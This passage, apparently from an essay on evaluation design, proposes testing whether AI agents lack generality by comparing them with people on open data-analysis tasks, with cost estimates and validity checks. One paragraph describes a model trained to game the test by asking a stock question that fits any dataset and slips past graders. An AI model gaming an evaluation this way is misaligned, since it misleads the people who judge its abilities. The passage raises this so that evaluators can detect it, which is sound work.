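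The designers would decide in advance what counts against generality, such as an interval entirely above 0.5. The invented result would meet that condition. Poor statistical skills could not easily explain it, because they would lower the agents' grades in both versions. The general difficulty of open tasks could not easily explain it either, because people face that too. The designers could test for other kinds of narrowness separately. Agents that did well in health and badly in ecology, while people did equally well in both, would be narrow in range. To test learning, the designers could give agents and people five datasets in a row from one agency, with the graders' comments after each, and see whether only the people improved.

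Showing that agents have no such weakness would cost more. Even if the measured $G$ were exactly zero, it would take about 140 datasets for the interval to fit between −0.5 and 0.5. At 40 hours per analyst and two hours per grader, the version with 40 datasets needs 3,200 hours of analysis and 960 of grading. With analysts at $60 an hour and graders at $100, that is about $290,000 for one AI model. The version with 140 datasets would cost about $1 million.

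Laboratories could also prepare models for this test. New data would prevent models from relying on memorized answers, but a model could still learn to ask a safe question that suits almost any dataset, such as whether a result differs between regions. A grader who sees one report at a time might not notice, so the designers should count how often each agent asks the same question. The test also tells the agent that there is a question to find, which workers in many jobs are not told.

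Finally, the designers would have to show that the grades predict performance in real work. They could test a dozen models and see whether grades in the open version predict supervisors' ratings of the same models in real jobs. The grades would have to predict those ratings better than a plain average of existing benchmarks does. In Zhu's data, such an average was already a good predictor of scores on a benchmark left out of the average.
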